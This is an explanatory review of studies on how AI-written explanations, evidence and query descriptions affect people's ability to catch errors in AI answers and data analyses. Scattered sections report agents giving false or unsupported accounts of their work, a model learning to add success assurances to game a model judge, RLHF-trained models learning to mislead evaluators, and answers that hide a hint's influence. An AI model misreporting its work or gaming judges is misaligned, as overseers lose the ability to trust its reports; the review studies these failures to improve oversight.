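In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations worked very differently in two kinds of task. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the other, 80 people answered LSAT questions. Both experiments split people into groups of 20, and the AI was right on 60% of the problems. Besides the AI's answer, some groups saw an explanation written by a language model or the probability the AI gave to each option. One LSAT group saw explanations based on a commercial preparation guide.

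| Shown to participants | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| Answer only | – | – | 53.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| **LSAT questions** | | | |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
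| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

(The dashes mark rates that the paper gives only in a chart.)

A person recovered only by rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one. This is harder than avoiding false acceptance, so a recovery rate of 27.5% does not mean that people accepted the AI's wrong answer in the other 72.5% of cases.

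On the visual puzzles, people who read an explanation had the lowest recovery rate of any group. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations hide errors, but the evidence is weak. They chose the ten puzzles separately for each kind of support, and they paired the explanations with one model's answers and the probabilities with another's. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the puzzles or to the kinds of mistake the models made. They also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, presumably by mistake, so there is no usable test of whether the difference in recovery could be due to chance.

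In an earlier study from the same paper, 27 participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either in prose or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

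Explanations helped much more in the LSAT experiment. With the AI's explanation, people agreed with more of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 24 points higher than with the answer alone (p < .001) and higher than the AI's own 60%. None of the quiz and exam experiments discussed earlier found a gain this large.

The recovery figures are less certain than the accuracy figures. People recovered in 38 of 80 chances with an explanation and 22 of 80 without, and all the chances came from the same four questions. If the chances were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 5 to 35 points, but the true interval is probably wider because each person had four chances.

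The much larger LSAT-style experiment by Fernandes and colleagues also gives reason for caution, because a summary of GPT-5's reasoning did not help people solve more problems. This may be because a summary of reasoning mainly describes how the model reached one answer. Cohen and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT to write a sentence or two about each of the four possible answers, which let readers compare them. If so, the LSAT experiment supports explaining the alternatives more than it supports explanations in general.

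Cohen and colleagues suggest instead that prose helps with verbal problems because it is in the same form as the task, whereas people solving a visual puzzle must turn sentences back into shapes. The written directions in the maze study fit this account well. Both accounts could be right, and an experiment could distinguish them by explaining one option to some LSAT participants and all four to others.

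The paper's title describes only half of its findings. In both experiments that compared groups, the kind of support that people rated clearest and most trustworthy also gave them the highest accuracy, even though the abstract calls trust, confidence and perceived clarity poor predictors of performance.

### Evidence without a verdict

In the trivia experiment, links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, but adding an explanation undid most of the benefit. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a similar contrast in more detail in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study of amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people judge other AI systems' work. Participants decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached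 a verdict. Different groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this work.

The main analysis covers the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. Only 60.5% of its verdicts on them were right, so a person who accepted every verdict would often have been wrong.

People who saw only the search results and selected quotations were correct 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people who worked unaided (p = .009). When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% unaided, a difference that could easily be chance. If reaching the same verdict as the assistant counts as accepting it, sensitivity rose from roughly 0.85 unaided to 1.18 with the evidence. This means the evidence helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones and didn't just make them more accepting.

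People who saw the evidence together with the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the assistant was right (86%). But when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people with no help (p < .001). Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than people with no help.

Part of the advantage of evidence comes from how the researchers defined a mistake. They counted the assistant as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, even if the quotations it had found were accurate and relevant. Readers who saw only those quotations did not see the faulty last step. Similarly, a data-analysis assistant might fetch the right table and then compute the wrong average from it. If it had fetched the wrong table, showing the table would help only a reader who recognised the error.

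The overall benefit of evidence is also less certain than the harm from wrong verdicts. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and evidence alone was the only one that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = .023). Even if none of the help worked, the chance of at least one result that strong in nine tests could be as high as one in five. Later, when the pool of participants had more practice and was more accurate unaided, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing these participants everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help (p = .004).

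In another fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people could inspect the evidence behind an AI's verdict whenever they wanted. They inspected it less often when they also had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is sensible and saves time when explanations are reliable, but a convincing explanation for a wrong answer gives people no reason to check the evidence.

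### Readers who can do the check

Evidence and visible steps help only readers who know what a correct answer would look like. Nearly everyone knows that a path can't pass through a wall, but fewer people know that joining two data tables can repeat an order total.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested explanations on a task that requires more judgement. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to decide whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by crediting effort rather than ability. GPT-4 gave a verdict that was right 80% of the time. It could also explain its reasoning in text, highlight the words that it thought met the standard, or do both. Averaged over the 95 people, the results were:

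| Shown with the task | Accepted right | Accepted wrong | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83.0% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 0.41 | −0.75 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 85.0% | 72.4% | 73.5% | 0.44 | −0.82 |
| Verdict and text | 86.5% | 77.4% | 73.7% | 0.35 | −0.93 |
| Verdict, highlighting and text | 87.9% | 77.9% | 74.9% | 0.40 | −0.97 |

Text explanations made people accept significantly more verdicts, both right and wrong (p = .004 for each). They lowered the criterion and left sensitivity about the same, as explanations did in most of the earlier comparisons. Highlighting had no significant effect on either acceptance rate. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, although both raised the typical time per decision from 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13.

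By contrast, highlighting helped a great deal in the mazes, because it showed a complete route, which proves that an exit can be reached. When a few words were highlighted in a tutor's message, readers could see what the AI had focused on but still had to decide whether the praise was good.

When shown only the AI's verdict, the tutors accepted 66.0% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 75.5% for the other participants. They also rejected more of the right ones, and across all conditions they were slightly less accurate (71.2% compared with 74.7%). Chen and colleagues present this as a paradox of expertise, but the tutors were no better than the others without AI (69.6% compared with 71.4%), so the study provides little evidence about experts who are better at the task. The results do suggest that professional experience can make people more sceptical of an AI without making them better at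 finding its mistakes.

### Explanations only when trust is too low or too high

If an explanation mainly makes people more accepting of an AI's advice, a designer could show one only to people who are too suspicious of it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 cases, first deciding alone and then seeing an AI's advice. After each case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

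Doctors' trust strongly affected whether they accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then gave some participants an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their trust was below 5. At those moments, people rejected fewer right answers and made better decisions overall. Showing the same kind of explanation every time did not bring similar benefits, and it made the doctors' decisions less accurate. When trust was above 8, a short list of reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance without an equal rise in rejected right answers.

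In a final test with a real language model, 30 people received this kind of adjusted help on the science questions and 30 did not. When trust was high, people with the help switched to the model's answer in 42.4% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 56.4% for people without it. When trust was low, people with the help rejected 44.4% of the model's right answers, compared with 65.1% for people without it.

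These counter-arguments may have worked because they gave people some information about the model's uncertainty. The model had attempted each question ten times, and people saw an argument for the other answer only if at least one attempt had reached it. The two-sided explanations in the exam study, by contrast, included an argument against every answer, regardless of the model's uncertainty.

The counter-arguments may have helped partly by slowing people down, since making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance when trust was high in a separate experiment. The comparisons cover only moments when people reported low or high trust. The help people received could have affected their later trust, so the people compared at those moments may have differed in other ways.

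The method would be hard to copy in a commercial assistant. Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, which gave them a good basis for rating their trust, and the software had direct access to those ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried five ways of estimating trust from a person's past interactions, but none could reliably detect when trust was low or high.

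## How can a description of a query sound right while the computation is wrong?

Many sentences in the narration of a data analysis would read the same whether the query was right or wrong, so the narration rarely contains a flaw as obvious as a maze route that crosses a wall. A reader's chance of noticing a mistake depends on whether the narration restates the question, describes the code or interprets the result.

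### Restating, describing and interpreting

Suppose the shop's assistant had written a fuller account:

> Your average order value was $86.67. I matched each order to its items and averaged the order totals. Customers are spending close to $90 at a time, so free delivery on orders over $100 could persuade them to add another item.

The opening sentence restates the question and fills in a number. Readers can't see the mistake in it, because a correct query would have led to the same sentence with $80 in it. The label "average order value" doesn't reveal the mistake either. The assistant's query gave its output that name before the database had calculated anything, so the name reflects what the owner asked for rather than what the database computed.

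The middle sentence describes the code, and it is probably the only one that would have been worded differently if the query had been correct. The assistant didn't need to match orders to items to calculate the right average. A reader who knows about fan traps could spot the error from the mention of that matching, but the owner probably couldn't.

The last sentence treats $86.67 as a fact about customers and bases advice to the owner on it. The advice is reasonable, which may make the figure seem reasonable too, but the same advice would be about as reasonable if the average were $80.

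An assistant can also treat a number as meaningful when it had grounds to reject it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated industrial projects in which some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. One such analysis is the process capability index, which measures how well a factory keeps its products within specification but means little if the process is unstable. On one set of tasks, the models calculated this index in 216 of 234 attempts even though the data had shown that the process was unstable.

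An invalid number does little harm if the report leaves it out, so quality-control experts read a sample of reports from 11 of the models. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where a check had failed, with a 95% interval of 31% to 61%. In other cases, the models left out the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

### A wrong query with a confident explanation

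In *From Questions to Queries to Insights*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) published a wrong query and the explanation a model wrote for it. Their assistant answers questions about 4.4 million road crashes in Wisconsin. They asked it how many pedestrian crashes Milwaukee County had in each season of 2023. The right answer is 141 in summer, 141 in autumn, 130 in spring and 123 in winter.

The assistant's query selected the right crashes but grouped them by month, so the database returned 12 rows instead of four. The explanation gave a total of 544 crashes, with the most in the summer months (58 in July and 50 in August) and the fewest in February (39).

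Someone reading this explanation would probably conclude that summer is the most dangerous season for pedestrians, although summer and autumn tied. The four seasons add up to 535 crashes, not 544, and January had 32, fewer than February. Subtracting January and February from the winter total leaves 52 for December, more than the explanation's figure for August.

The explanation uses the question's terms, gives some specific numbers and describes a pattern in them, but it never describes the query. The monthly figures suggest that the assistant grouped the crashes wrongly, but the reader has to notice that the four seasonal totals are missing. The model also misread the rows the query returned, so even a correct query might not have produced a correct explanation.

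The assistant ran on a small model that an agency can keep on its own computers, and a stronger model might have avoided some of these errors. But more elaborate systems also make silent errors. DS-STAR is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, and it repeatedly checks its own work. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports that DS-STAR made 405 silent errors in 1,054 data-analysis tasks, while a system that added automatic checks on individual operations made 289.

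Output can also be correctly structured but contain wrong values. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business data, agents produced 1,750 dashboard data sources that met the structural requirements, but 1,171 of them scored zero for the accuracy of their values.

### Which errors does a faithful description expose?

Even when a description matches the query, some errors are much easier to spot in it than others. The descriptions below are invented, but they are based on the kinds of mistakes and data problems that researchers have reported.

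| Error | Faithful description | Who could spot the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | "I calculated the mean efficiency." | Anyone who asked for the median and knows the difference |
| Loose text filter | "I kept solar cells whose composition includes tin." | A chemist who wanted lead-free cells and knows that tin–lead alloys also match |
| Duplicated rows | "I matched each order to its items and averaged the order totals." | Someone who knows that a join can repeat rows |
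| Misread column | "I counted crashes where BIKEFLAG was Y." | Someone who wanted motorcycles and knows that this column records bicycles |
| Missing values | "I counted crashes where the alcohol flag was not Y." | Someone who knows how the database stores blanks and how SQL treats them |

A wrong statistic is the easiest error to find, because one precise word in the description, such as "mean", can reveal it. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, report queries that calculated means when the question asked for medians, and text filters that mixed lead-free tin solar cells with tin–lead ones. A smooth but vague description could hide either mistake. "I calculated the typical efficiency" fits both a mean and a median, and "I selected the tin-based cells" doesn't reveal that the filter was too loose.

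Misread columns are the clearest example of how readable prose can remove a clue to an error. Zhu and colleagues' assistant answered a question about motorcycles using BIKEFLAG, which marks crashes involving bicycles, instead of CYCLFLAG. A description that named the column would give a careful reader something to look up. One that said "motorcycle crashes" instead would be easier to read but would only restate the question.

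Missing values can make a description misleading even when it matches the code word for word. In the Wisconsin database, the alcohol flag is "Y" if the police suspected alcohol, "UNKN" if they did not know, and otherwise blank. A query for "not Y" would count only the crashes marked "UNKN", because SQL treats a comparison with a blank as neither true nor false and leaves the row out. Most people would expect the blanks to be included. Zhu and colleagues gave their assistant a special rule for such questions. They also found queries that checked for flags equal to "N", a value the database does not use. Such a query can return zero and make it look as though no crashes of that kind happened.

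Some errors come from the data rather than the query. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026) prepared a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime records by replacing missing crime types with "OTHER OFFENSE" and missing dates with the most common date in the same year. Even an accurate description of a query that counts crimes by type or date would not reveal these replacements.

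One task in *Argo-Bench* was to count the location reports that a courier company's app sent in January. The app sent a report every half hour while a courier waited for a job, but the company's database kept only the hourly ones. Of the 47 runs that finished, 29 gave 13,575,751, the number of reports in the database. The right answer was 14,541,453, so these runs were about 6.6% too low. An analyst who ran several assistants and got the same answer might have taken this as confirmation, but they had all counted the same incomplete table.

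One of those models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, and then submitted the count anyway. That caveat was the part of the narration the reader most needed, but a manager who is shown the number on a slide will see the caveat only if someone copied it too.

Rerunning a query does not find these kinds of errors. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a reporting system that reruns the query behind every figure and withholds any figure it can't reproduce. The paper acknowledges that this protects "arithmetic faithfulness, not definitional correctness". The shop's query would pass because it returns $86.67 every time.

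### When the description and the code disagree

A description can also be false. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 100 questions from BIRD, a standard test of text-to-SQL systems. In one version of the task, the model wrote a short summary of its planned operations before writing each query. 83 of the queries ran, but the summary, query and answer were consistent in only 67 cases. When the model wrote queries without summaries, 84 ran and 84 passed the corresponding check, so the inconsistencies seem to come mainly from the summaries.

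For example, a model can write that it will exclude trial accounts and then leave that filter out of the query. If the assistant presents the plan as its account of what it did, even a reader who knows what to look for will find nothing wrong, because the plan is sensible and the error is only in the query.

Dutta and Moharir also checked the queries behind the 22 questions that the model answered correctly after writing a summary. Thirteen failed, either because the query differed from the reference in an important way or because the checker could not confirm that it was equivalent. Some of these answers may have been right by luck, but the checker can also reject a valid query written in an unusual way. The 95% interval for the share that failed is 36% to 79%.

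Even the number in the narration may be wrong. Rao and colleagues used a language model in their assistant to turn each query result into a sentence. They examined 849 answers for which the query had returned a single whole number of at least 1,000. Only 399 (47%) repeated that number exactly. In one case, the query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the answer gave 2,158,806.

Roughly one answer in five copied the number correctly in the earlier runs, and all of them did in the later runs, although the researchers had not changed their code. They suggest that the company hosting the model may have changed something, but they could not confirm this. The 47% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often assistants miscopy numbers. Still, the errors show why a product should insert the figure directly from the database instead of having a model retype it.

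Longer reports give an assistant more chances to misreport what it did. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined research papers written by nine AI agents, which had also run the experiments. Its first analysis used the verdicts of a model that had checked the papers against the agents' files. The papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether readers could trace the numbers. They failed only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values, a more blatant form of cheating.

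People then examined 211 numerical results from 18 of the papers and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. For 47 of these, the number appeared in the files but measured something else. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score came from the method the new one was meant to beat. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching number in the files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds.

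In these mistakes, as in the shop's, a computer did calculate the figure, but the words attached to it are wrong. Searching the files for each reported number would not find the problem. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this, the search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

One of the nine agents failed none of the checks that compared text with code, while six failed between 56% and 84% of them. The failure rates also depend on the judge, since a second model passed twice as many papers as the original judge in a sample of 30. The finding that most unsupported numbers came from the wrong place is more secure because it is based on human labels.

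In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real users and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one case from the same collection of conversations, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its code had discarded every instruction for creating them because each one began with a comment. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors, a warning that the shop's owner would not get.

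Part of the problem may be how people build these systems. In one research system, only 3 of 15 papers matched their code, which *ScientistOne* (2026) attributes to a design that produced the code and the paper in disconnected stages. Rao and colleagues' assistant had a milder form of the same weakness, because the step that wrote the answer received only the first ten rows of a result, although some correct results had as many as 77. A model can still write a paragraph that sounds complete when it has only partial information.

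Newer models may make fewer false claims, but the improvement is uneven. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) counted hallucinations, or unsupported statements, in papers written by coding agents. OpenAI's Codex agent averaged 10.2 per paper with GPT-5 and 3.0 with GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Code fell only from 12.0 with Sonnet 4 to 10.4 with Sonnet 4.6. Most of the hallucinations were in the methods and experiments sections, which are the hardest to check without the code.

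### Why polished prose does not mean correct work

A language model can write a good paragraph about a calculation it got wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model generates explanations of its answers the same way it generates the answers, without access to information about how it reached them. Asking for an explanation can even change the answer. A model's account of why it chose a particular join may therefore be a plausible reconstruction.

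Recent experiments show how much an answer can leave out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched for words related to the hint in the reasoning trace and in the answer shown to the user:

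| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the trace contained a possible sign of the hint's influence that did not appear in the answer. The share varied widely by model, from 19.6% to 94.7%.

Counting words is a crude method, however. Reasoning traces often run to thousands of words or word fragments, so they have more chances to include a common term such as "source" or "pattern", whether or not the hint mattered. An answer can also acknowledge a hint without using any of the counted words. The experiment used exam-style questions, so the 55.4% doesn't measure how often data analyses come with misleading narration.

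Data analysis has an advantage here because the query records what the database did. A model could describe that query accurately every time, but it may have had little training that rewards doing so.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that when the training reward was an imperfect guide to correctness, models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

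They also trained models by rewarding only correct answers to questions and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, which led evaluators to choose "unsure". This is evidence that rewarding correctness can leave right answers poorly explained, while rewarding approval can make wrong answers sound better. Neither kind of training directly rewards a model for describing its query accurately.

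That experiment is two years old and does not show how strongly the same problem affects current assistants. But later work suggests that replacing human evaluators with models does not remove it. Yang and colleagues report that a model in their Qwen-AgentWorld system learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a model judge without making its predictions more accurate. They also cite a test in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, so bare assurances do not fool every judge. Assurances are a greater risk when they accompany an answer that is already plausible.

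A model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer when asked to. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues told models to convince people that a wrong answer to a common-sense question was right. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating of how convincing the wrong answers were from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5. The gains for two other models were 0.1 points or less.

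The ratings people gave before seeing any explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three models' groups, so the comparison between models is unreliable. People rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although every one defended a wrong answer. Ajwani and colleagues used another model to classify the explanations, and it labelled 79 of 100 as using selective evidence. An explanation can mislead by leaving out relevant facts even when everything it states is true, as happened when the shop's assistant accidentally left out the repeated rows.

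### How much could a model judge tell from the prose?

Han and colleagues' study of solar-cell research, published in November 2026, gives the most direct measure of how little the prose of a database answer can reveal about the computation behind it. The judge was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, so the study shows what a capable and well-informed reader could detect from the text, but not how managers or scientists would behave.

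The researchers wrote 755 questions about perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells, and calculated the right answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. The questions covered medians, counts, comparisons and trends over several years. Six systems, all using the same small model, answered each question in two to five sentences. One system could search papers and query the database with SQL, four could only search the papers, and one had no sources.

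The SQL system was the most accurate, with 52.6% of its answers correct, compared with 13.6% to 19.6% for the four systems that only searched papers. Its mistakes were also the hardest for the judge, Claude, to detect. Claude saw only the question and the prose, and accepted 46.6% of the SQL system's wrong answers but only 6% to 11% of the other systems' wrong answers.

Some of that difference reflects Claude's general readiness to accept the SQL system's answers. The published totals imply that, from prose alone, Claude accepted about 84% of the SQL system's right answers and about 58% of those from the other five systems combined. The researchers hid the systems' names, but most batches contained answers from only one system, so Claude could have become more lenient after seeing several plausible ones in a row. Mixing the systems within each batch would have ruled this out.

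The researchers also gave Claude more to work with. In one condition it saw the SQL queries and up to 50 rows of their results as well as any passages the system had retrieved, and in another it saw the correct answer. The table shows its verdicts on the SQL system:

| What Claude saw besides the question and answer | Accepted right | Accepted wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 46.6% | 1.09 | −0.46 |
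| Retrieved material, queries and results | 75.8% | 26.0% | 1.34 | −0.03 |
| The correct answer | – | 0.8% | – | – |

(The 84% follows from the paper's overall figures, and d′ and c follow from the acceptance rates. The paper does not give the missing rate separately for the SQL system.)

Seeing the queries let Claude find means that should have been medians, filters that were too loose, and queries that counted materials with three components as having two. But it also rejected more right answers. Its sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose from 1.09 to 1.34, while its criterion, which measures how readily it accepted answers, moved from −0.46 almost to zero. Much of the fall in false acceptance therefore came from Claude becoming more sceptical, and only part from better sensitivity. Even with the code, it accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers.

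The systems' answers stated a finding and cited papers, but they were not designed to describe the query step by step. The 46.6% is therefore best read as a measure of how easily errors go unnoticed in prose that mainly restates the question and reports a result. A faithful description of each query might have helped Claude notice some of the mistakes that the code revealed, but the study did not test this.

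Other model judges have also missed many errors. In the study of AI-written papers, Claude Opus 5.5 saw each number in context with the three best matches from the agent's files, and accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers. In the Wisconsin study, the small model that wrote the queries also judged the results, and it accepted 33 of the 55 wrong ones. Giving it the official column definitions reduced this to 31. When asked to work through a checklist of evidence, it accepted 51.

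## What happens when people check AI-written queries and analyses?

Several studies have watched people check AI-written queries and analyses, which is much closer to the shop owner's situation than answering quiz questions. People caught many errors. The prose sometimes helped them, but it also sometimes helped reassure them about a wrong analysis. The researchers usually gave everyone the same kind of prose or changed several parts of the interface at once, so we learn more from these studies about how people check an analysis than about how much the prose affects their verdict.

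### Errors the narration exposed

Gu and colleagues gave 22 professionals scenarios in which an intern had used an AI assistant and wasn't sure whether the answer was right. Each person checked one to four analyses from a set of ten. Eight of the ten contained errors, all made by Code Interpreter, OpenAI's tool for writing and running analysis code. Besides the explanation and the hidden code, participants had a side panel with the original data and the tables each step produced.

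In one task, the intern had asked which hotels ranked worse this year than in 2021. The data included columns called "2021" and "Past_rank". In its explanation, the assistant wrote that it assumed "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, and it described "Past_rank" as a past rank from an unclear year. But "2021" was only a flag, so the assistant had compared this year's ranks with the wrong column. Five of the six people who checked this analysis noticed a possible problem, two of them using only the explanation and the code.

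Stating the assumption helped because participants then knew what to look up. They had a description of every column, so they could find out what the flag meant. Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the assistant stated its assumptions clearly, but the assistant did not do this in every task.

In another task, the assistant had to find which city had the most incoming flights, and how many flights each airline had to that city with a week left until departure. It applied its filters in the wrong order and counted bookings instead of distinct flights. Two people noticed the wrong order from the explanation. A third thought 2,800 flights sounded like too many for a day and looked at the procedure. A fourth doubted the results table at first but, after comparing the explanation and the code with the data, decided that the result "looked more or less correct".

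### Errors the data exposed

In a third task, the intern asked for the five best-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue. The assistant selected products with the brand name "Nivea" and missed those listed under "Nivea Men". Even a faithful explanation would sound like the original request, because the intern wanted Nivea products sorted by rating. To catch the error, the reader has to discover that the catalogue lists the brand under two names.

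All four people who checked this analysis noticed a possible problem. One had seen in the original table that more than five products had a rating of 5, and couldn't understand why the assistant's top five included lower ratings. They went back through the intermediate tables and code and noticed "Nivea Men" in the data. Another person filtered the original table by brand and checked individual products.

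Access to the data did not always help people catch errors. In the task about returned items, the assistant had counted units instead of distinct products. One participant went through the original data by hand, but used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like. The participant accepted the analysis because the results table matched this expectation, but both came from the same misreading.

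An appendix to the paper lists the main steps in all 52 checks, which allows a rough count of how often people noticed a possible problem:

| What was wrong with the analysis | Checks | Noticed a possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misread the data | 14 | 13 |
| The assistant calculated wrongly | 15 | 10 |
| The assistant misread the question | 10 | 5 |
| Nothing | 13 | 6 |

(One of the three analyses with a wrong calculation also misread the data.)

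People suspected a problem about as often when the analysis was right as when the assistant had misread the question. If that pattern is real, a simple explanation is that the assistant's wording can hide a misreading. For example, an assistant that counts units instead of products can still call them "items", the intern's own word. However, each row covers only two or three analyses, which differed in many other ways. The appendix also doesn't show whether people found the real problem or what verdict they reached, and some may have rejected an analysis without a separate moment of noticing a problem.

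The participants were also unusually alert. They had practised on an analysis with a deliberate error, the researchers had warned them that the assistant might have misunderstood something, and they had about 40 minutes for a few analyses. Everyone saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether people would have caught more or fewer errors without one. Gu and colleagues suggest varying the parts of the explanation in future work.

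### Explanations built from the query

The explanations in that study came from the same model as the code, so they could leave out a step or misdescribe it. A program can avoid this by translating the query itself. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, describe a system called STEPS that does so in four stages:

1. It parses the SQL, which means working out how the parts of the query fit together, and splits it into clauses.
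2. It translates the keywords, operators and names in each clause using fixed rules. SELECT becomes "Return", for example, and ORDER BY becomes "Sort the records based on".
3. It joins the translated pieces into a sentence for each clause.
4. It puts the sentences in the order in which the database carries out the clauses, which is not the order in which people write them.

For the shop's query, rules like these would produce something close to this:

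> 1. Match the orders with the order items that have the same order ID.
> 2. Return the average order total and the number of rows.

No language model writes these sentences, so they cannot describe a filter that the query doesn't contain. If an assistant's plan excluded trial accounts but its query didn't, the explanation would leave out that step too, and a careful reader could notice.

But this explanation would be no better than the assistant's original sentence at warning the shop's owner about the repeated order totals. A translation of the query describes its operations, but the totals repeat because of what those operations do to these particular tables, which the query's wording doesn't show.

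An interface can fill this gap by showing the data. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) watched three people use STEPS, then built such an interface on top of it, called *SQLucid*. The three people found it slow to locate the tables and columns named in the explanations and struggled to understand joins. In SQLucid, pointing at a column name in the explanation highlights that column in the database and in the results. Clicking on a step shows the table the query has produced by that point.

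If the shop's owner clicked on the first step, they would see a table of six rows, with the $120 order in three of them. The owner could find this odd without knowing what a join does. With thousands of orders, the repeats would be harder to spot, although the number of rows might still look too high.

SQLucid runs each step on the whole database. An earlier tool, DIY, also explained queries step by step but ran them on a small sample, which could confuse users when the sample results did not match the full ones. A fan trap can also fail to show up in a small sample.

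### Finding errors and repairing them

An explanation can help someone find an error without helping them correct it. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, gave 26 people from a university a series of wrong queries to repair. Nine were new to SQL, ten had some knowledge of it and seven were experienced. Each had 45 minutes and worked through about 22 queries. For each query, the software randomly chose one of four kinds of support:

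| Support | Correct after repair | Seconds per correct repair | People who found it most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 | 7 |
| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% | 111 | 13 |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 | 5 |
| Chatbot (MISP) | 53% | 129 | 1 |

Accuracy (p = .82) and speed (p = .52) did not differ significantly between the four. Half of the participants still ranked the step-by-step explanation as the most useful, and nobody ranked it last. In a questionnaire, most participants said it was effective for identifying the wrong part of a query, but half said it was not useful for repairs. DIY's menus let people replace one name with another, but not add, remove or rearrange clauses.

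Ning and colleagues measured only whether the repaired query was correct, so the claim that explanations helped people find errors rests on what participants thought. Some participants described plausible ways the explanations helped. One understood a long query only after reading the shorter steps, and another realised something was wrong when a step returned an empty table. The second clue would not help with the shop's query, which returns full tables at every step.

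The way the researchers cleaned their data could also have hidden a benefit of the tools. If someone ignored the tool provided for a query, the researchers counted that query under direct editing. Experts used the step-by-step explanation for 53% of the queries that came with it, while novices used it for 86%. One expert said most errors could be found at first glance. The direct-editing group may therefore have gained extra expert queries and extra easy ones, which would make direct editing look better than it was.

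Every query in the experiment was wrong, and participants knew they had to fix it, so the study cannot measure how well people tell wrong queries from right ones.

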